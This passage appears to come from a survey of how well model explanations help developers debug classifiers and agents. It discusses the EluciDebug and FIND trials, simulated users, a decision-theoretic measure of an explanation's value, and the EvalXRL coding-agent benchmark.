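Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) came fairly close to such a trial in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*. They tested EluciDebug, the e-mail sorter that lets users see and adjust the weight of each word. They gave 77 people 30 minutes to improve a classifier that sorted messages into "hockey" and "baseball". The classifier had learned from only five messages on each topic, and another 1,185 messages were unlabeled.

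Forty people used the full program, which explained each prediction and let them label messages, add or remove words, and change the importance of words. The other 37 used a version without explanations and could only label messages. Kulesza and colleagues measured the classifiers with the F1 score, which combines the share of a class's predictions that are right with the share of its members that the classifier finds. A perfect classifier scores 1.

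| | Full program | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled, on average | 47 | 182 |
| Changes to words, on average | 61 | Not possible |
| F1 with a short list of words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 with all words in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The third row describes the classifiers that people worked with. To keep the explanations readable, the program started with only the ten most informative words. The labels-only version chose the ten words again after every label, while users of the full program edited the list themselves. With these short lists, the group with explanations did 8 points better.

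The last row comes from a later analysis in which the classifier used every word in the labelled messages and ignored the changes people had made to the words. The labels-only group scored 7 points higher than the group with explanations, because it had labelled almost four times as many messages. The group with explanations still scored slightly higher than it did with its own edited lists. The short list made the explanations manageable, but it also limited the score of the labels-only group, which rose from 0.77 to 0.94 without it.

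The result also depends on whether effort is measured in actions or in time. After the same number of actions (each one label or one change to a word), the group with explanations had classifiers at least as good as the labels-only group's, whichever words the classifiers used. After 30 minutes, the labels-only group had better classifiers when the classifiers could use all the words. Kulesza and colleagues conclude that people may do better to label many messages when labelling is quick, and that explanations are more useful when labels are scarce or expensive.

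The trial had no arm in which people could edit words without seeing explanations, so it can't separate the effect of editing from the effect of the explanations. This matters because people added an average of 34.5 words that the classifier wasn't using, and a hockey fan can think of "goalie" without seeing an explanation of the classifier. The program showed how many messages contained a word as the user typed it, which may have helped people choose. One participant in the labels-only group complained that there was "no way to highlight key words/terms", which is a complaint about the missing feedback tool as much as the missing explanations.

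People who saw explanations understood the classifier better. They scored 15.8 out of 24 on a test of how it worked, compared with 10.4 for people who saw none, although those who saw explanations also had a list of the classifier's important words in front of them during the test. People who understood the classifier better tended to end up with better classifiers, but the correlation was only 0.28.

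The trial also had no sham or bug-disclosed arms. The classifier's main problem was a lack of training data, so the trial is more informative about teaching a new classifier than about finding a hidden fault.

### FIND: switching off features

Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, tested a repair of faults that were already in the training data. Their classifiers were small neural networks that turn a text into 30 internal features and then predict a class from them. The repair has four steps:

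1. For each feature, collect the phrases in the training data that activate it most, and show them as a word cloud.
2. Ask ten crowd workers which class the word cloud fits.
3. Switch off the feature if the majority's answer differs from the class that the network uses the feature for.
4. Retrain the last layer on the original data, keeping the rest of the network fixed.

The repaired network computes

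p = softmax((W ⊙ Q) · f + b)

where f is the list of features, W holds the weights that connect them to the classes, b is a constant for each class, and softmax turns the results into probabilities. Q is a table of ones in which the developer replaces a feature's column with zeros to switch it off, and ⊙ multiplies W and Q entry by entry.

The researchers tested FIND on classifiers with a gender bias and on classifiers that had to work on a new kind of text. They measured part of the bias as

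|FPR − FPR_male| + |FPR − FPR_female|

where FPR is the false positive rate on all texts and the other two are the rates on texts that mention men or women. A lower value means less bias. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. Each figure is an average over three networks:

| Classifier and test | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christianity or atheism, newsgroup posts | Macro F1 | 0.853 | 0.828 |
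| The same classifier, web pages | Macro F1 | 0.731 | 0.799 |
| Sentiment, clothing reviews | Macro F1 | 0.862 | 0.856 |
| The same classifier, music reviews | Macro F1 | 0.695 | 0.701 |
| Surgeon or nurse, biographies | Gender bias | 0.250 | 0.163 |
| Abusive or not, online posts | Gender bias | 0.232 | 0.303 |

The religion classifier improved by almost 7 points on the web pages, which Ribeiro and colleagues had collected for their own experiment. It had relied on the names of people who posted to the newsgroups, which the workers rejected as features. The clothing reviews had no such obvious shortcut, and the gain on music reviews was less than 1 point.

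In the last row, the repair made the bias worse. Many features in this classifier responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, such as "these girls are terrible". The workers judged these features relevant to abuse, so they stayed on. Switching off other features may have made the classifier rely on them more.

The researchers then asked one annotator to switch off every feature that involved gendered words. This lowered the bias to 0.205, but macro F1 fell from 0.783 to 0.743. In the biographies, the same policy lowered the bias to 0.118 with almost no further loss. The annotator knew which fault to look for, much as in a bug-disclosed arm. Both the workers and the annotator had the word clouds, so the comparison suggests that knowing the fault mattered more than seeing them. A developer who knows about a gender bias can also swap the gendered words in the training texts,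 as earlier studies did, without using explanations.

FIND had no group that gave feedback without explanations. It also lacked an arm in which the researchers retrained the last layer without switching anything off, and the bias and new-text experiments had no arm in which they switched off random features. An earlier experiment in the same paper gives a rough idea of what a random choice would do. Workers rated all 30 features of a classifier for restaurant reviews, and the researchers switched off ten at a time:

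| Features switched off | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.732 |
| The ten that workers rated lowest | 0.743 |
| The middle ten | 0.710 |
| The ten that workers rated highest | 0.676 |

The three groups average 0.710, roughly what one might expect from switching off ten features at random. The workers' choice scored about 3 points higher, so their ratings were informative. But it improved on the original classifier by only about 1 point, and scores varied by several points between networks. For a classifier of product reviews, switching off the ten lowest-rated features lowered the score from 0.829 to 0.821.

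The word clouds worked less well for a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word. Switching off the ten features with middling ratings did more harm than switching off the ten with the highest ratings. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest that the word clouds did not describe these features accurately.

### Perceptions and simulated users

*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) varied both whether people saw explanations and whether they could give feedback. The EluciDebug trial needed this kind of design, but the 2020 study was about people's perceptions of a model, so it can't show how much explanations add to a repair.

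Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni report in their survey that explanations of a poor model lowered people's trust, and that the chance to give feedback restored some of it. People were most frustrated when they saw explanations but could not respond to them. Those who could only confirm or correct labels described their feedback as inadequate. In a trial with volunteers, frustrated people may put in less effort or drop out, so a difference between arms could reflect motivation as well as information. The survey also reports that feedback only slightly improved models that were already reasonably good, so a trial that starts with a good model has little room to detect an effect.

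Four of the 15 studies in the survey used simulated feedback instead of people. In one text experiment, Teso and Kersting used an automatic method to mark 20% of the words as relevant, and a program answered every question from this list. Real feedback is less complete. The survey cites a study by Ghai and colleagues in which people focused on the few features that differed most from what they expected, ignored the rest, and were bad at correcting numerical weights. Real people also get interrupted and disagree with one another.

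Simulated users can also bias the comparison, because a program that already has a list of the relevant words could delete all the others without any explanation. If only the explanation arm has this information, the experiment compares a well-informed user with no user, and improvements that come from the list are attributed to the explanations. Koh and Liang avoided this in their spam test by giving the simulated user the correct labels regardless of the order in which it checked them.

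Studies with real participants may also recruit the wrong people. Rachum and colleagues cite a 2020 survey by Bhatt and colleagues, which found that the main users of explanations in practice were engineers debugging a model. But Kulesza and colleagues excluded anyone with more than introductory programming experience, and FIND used crowd workers. An engineer might get more from an explanation, or might find the fault without one.

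### How much an explanation could help

Before running a trial, researchers can ask how much any explanation could possibly add. Guo and colleagues answer this with decision theory. They describe a task by the possible states of the world s, the actions a that a person can choose, and a score u(a, s) for each combination. An ideal decision-maker who sees some information V always picks the action with the best expected score, and on average achieves

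R(V) = E[ max over a of E( u(a, s) | V ) ]

E is an average, first over the states that remain possible given V, then over the possible values of V. R(nothing) is the score of an ideal decision-maker who knows only how common each state is.

Guo and colleagues prove that someone who has the input and the model's prediction, and can draw every possible conclusion from them, learns nothing from an explanation computed from the two. Such explanations can only help people who don't fully use the information they have, which includes every real developer. The proof doesn't cover a developer who can't see everything the explanation is based on. For example, a person can learn something from a reading of a language model's activations that the model's replies don't contain.

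The Guo and colleagues framework defines three quantities:

- **Theoretic value.** How much better an ideal decision-maker does with all the available information than with none.
- **Human-complementary value.** How much of this gain remains after taking account of what people's own decisions already reveal.
- **Behavioural value.** How much better real people do with the explanation than without it, as measured in a randomised trial.

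Here is an invented example for debugging. Half of a hospital's X-ray models rely on a tag in the corner of the image. The only available repair crops the images, which also removes useful detail. The table gives the accuracy on images from a new hospital:

| | The model relies on the tag | The model ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | 90% | 74% |
| Leave alone | 70% | 90% |

A developer who knows nothing about a particular model should always repair it, which gives an average of 82%. An ideal developer who always works out whether the model uses the tag averages 90%, so the theoretic value is 8 points. Suppose real developers guess right 70% of the time without explanations. They then average 84.6%, which is 5.4 points below the ideal. If explanations raise their success rate to 80%, they average 86.4%. The behavioural value is then 1.8 points, a third of the possible 5.4.

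The same calculation can show that a trial isn't worth running. If a needless repair lowered accuracy only from 90% to 88%, repairing every model would give 89%, so even an explanation that revealed the fault perfectly could add at most 1 point. When a repair is easy and harmless, a developer should apply it to every model.

Guo and colleagues used the framework to interpret earlier trials. In the hotel-review experiment, people were poor at spotting deception on their own, so they had much room to improve, and explanations helped. In an experiment by Bansal, Wu and colleagues on the sentiment of product reviews, the effects of four kinds of explanation ranged from −2 to +1 percentage points. Most of these explanations contained almost no useful information that people's own judgements didn't already reflect. The researchers could have predicted this by first testing a few people without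 explanations.

They also applied it to a simple audit. A judge saw between one and five of a model's most important sparse autoencoder features and had to decide whether the model had trained on toxic comments. Features after the third added no information. The judge's accuracy rose by 2 percentage points with three features and by 4 with five, well below what an ideal judge could have achieved. The judge was a language model, Qwen3-14B, standing in for a person, and it only had to detect the problem, not repair it. Still, its shortfall against an ideal judge suggests that training the judge better might have helped more than improving the explanation. AuditBench's investigator similarly often failed to use evidence it already had.

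### Coding agents as developers

Human trials are slow and expensive, so Rachum and colleagues propose replacing the human developer with a coding agent, a language model that writes code. Their benchmark, EvalXRL, gives the coding agent a broken reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learned to act by trial and error from rewards. The coding agent can read the source code, run experiments, change parameters and retrain the program before it submits a repair. In some runs it also gets an explanation tool, which it can use as often as its budget allows.

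The planned tasks include collecting treasure on a grid, cooling a data centre and controlling traffic lights. Some faults are errors in the code or the rewards. Others come from a change of conditions, as when a cooling program trained in summer has to work in winter.

In one fault on the treasure grid, the program uses a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99. A reward's value is multiplied by this factor for each step needed to reach it. Suppose a treasure worth 10 is six steps away and a treasure worth 1 is one step away. With the correct factor, they are worth 10 · 0.99⁶ = 9.4 and 0.99, so the program goes for the large one. With the faulty factor, they are worth 0.007 and 0.3, so it goes for the small one. An explanation that splits the expected reward into its sources could show that the program neglects large treasures.

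The benchmark scores each repair by how much of the lost performance it restores:

score = (P_repaired − P_broken) / (P_healthy − P_broken)

Suppose the broken program earns a reward of 20 and a healthy one earns 100. If the coding agent raises the reward to 60 without a tool, it scores 0.5. If it raises the reward to 80 with a tool, it scores 0.75, and the tool's contribution is 0.25. Scores below 0 count as 0, and scores above 1 count as 1. A tool that misled the agent into making the program worse would therefore look useless rather than harmful, so Rachum and colleagues also plan to report the scores without these limits.

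They expect at least one tool to reduce the score for at least one fault by pointing to a real symptom that isn't the cause. They cite a similar finding from ordinary programming, where Haque and colleagues gave language models complete records of a program's execution and this improved repairs in only two of six combinations of model and dataset.

EvalXRL includes two of the controls that the human studies lacked. In one, the coding agent has the same access but no explanation tool. In the other, it receives a plain description of the fault. The benchmark has no sham arm, which would be useful because each tool comes with papers, documentation and example code. Reading about common failures in this material might help the coding agent even if the tool's output were random. Rachum and colleagues recognise part of this problem and suggest testing each tool with both long and short documentation.

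The faults may also be too easy. A capable coding agent could notice a discount factor of 0.3 just by reading the code, and if it scores close to 1 without a tool, a tool can't improve its score much. The changes of season or traffic leave more room for a tool to help, because they involve no error in the code. The synthetic faults may differ from those that developers meet in practice. An explanation that helps a language model may not help a person, so the researchers propose interviewing about 12 programmers to check this.

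EvalXRL is a design with no results yet, and its 2026 paper describes a pilot as the next step. The plan is to repeat each combination of tool and fault at least six times and to choose the final number after the pilot. If scores had a standard deviation of 0.2 across repetitions, six repetitions per arm would reliably detect only differences of about 0.33 or more, so the benchmark may need many more repetitions.

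Some evidence suggests that explanation and repair can work together in reinforcement learning. Rachum and colleagues report that LEGIBLE, a method by Tappler and colleagues (2025), diagnosed and repaired agents without retraining them and raised the total reward by up to 273% on a simulated motorway. That figure is the best case, and a large percentage gain can reflect a weak starting point. Nobody compared LEGIBLE head-to-head with other methods, so the gain doesn't show whether another explanation method, or a developer who just watched the car, would have done as well.

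### Explanations, tests or more data

Explanations have the clearest potential advantage when the test data don't reveal the fault. Suppose a shortcut appears in one image in 1,000. A test set of 500 images has a 61% chance of containing none, and a single affected image would change the accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. The 50,000 training images would contain about 50, and a developer who looked at explanations for them might notice the pattern. A behavioural test could then confirm the shortcut, but only after someone suspects it. Fifty images may still be too few for an automatic search, since Delzer and Bender had trouble with rare cases.

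More data from the same source won't help if every example contains the shortcut, like the nutrient gel in Schramowski and colleagues' images of sugar beet leaves. The plant biologist could use expert knowledge to reject the gel as evidence, even though no images showed that it was misleading.

Using explanations to reduce labelling makes more sense when labels are expensive. In the EluciDebug trial, the labels-only group labelled 135 more messages on average than the explanation group, and ended 7 points ahead when the classifier used all words. Deciding whether a message is about hockey takes only seconds. If each label required a doctor's opinion at £20, the extra labels would cost £2,700, and a few minutes with an explanation might be a better use of the doctor's time.

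More varied data can be used both to test a model and to improve it. Testing on X-rays from a second hospital lowers the score of a model that relies on the first hospital's tag, and training on them teaches the next version not to rely on it, even if the developer doesn't know that the tag is the problem. The developer can also rerun behavioural tests on every later version, whereas someone has to interpret each new set of explanations. Behavioural tests also measure what the developer cares about, while an explanation can improve without any change in behaviour, as Dembinsky and colleagues found. In AuditBench, the simplest ways of questioning a language model did better than most tools that read its internals.

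These arguments lead to different predictions that a trial could test. If explanations mainly help people notice rare faults, they should help more as the shortcut becomes rarer in the test data, and stop helping once people are told about it. If explanations mainly save labels, they should help most when the labelling budget is small. Researchers could test both predictions by planting the same shortcut at several frequencies and giving each arm several labelling budgets. Neither the EluciDebug trial nor FIND varied how rare the fault was.
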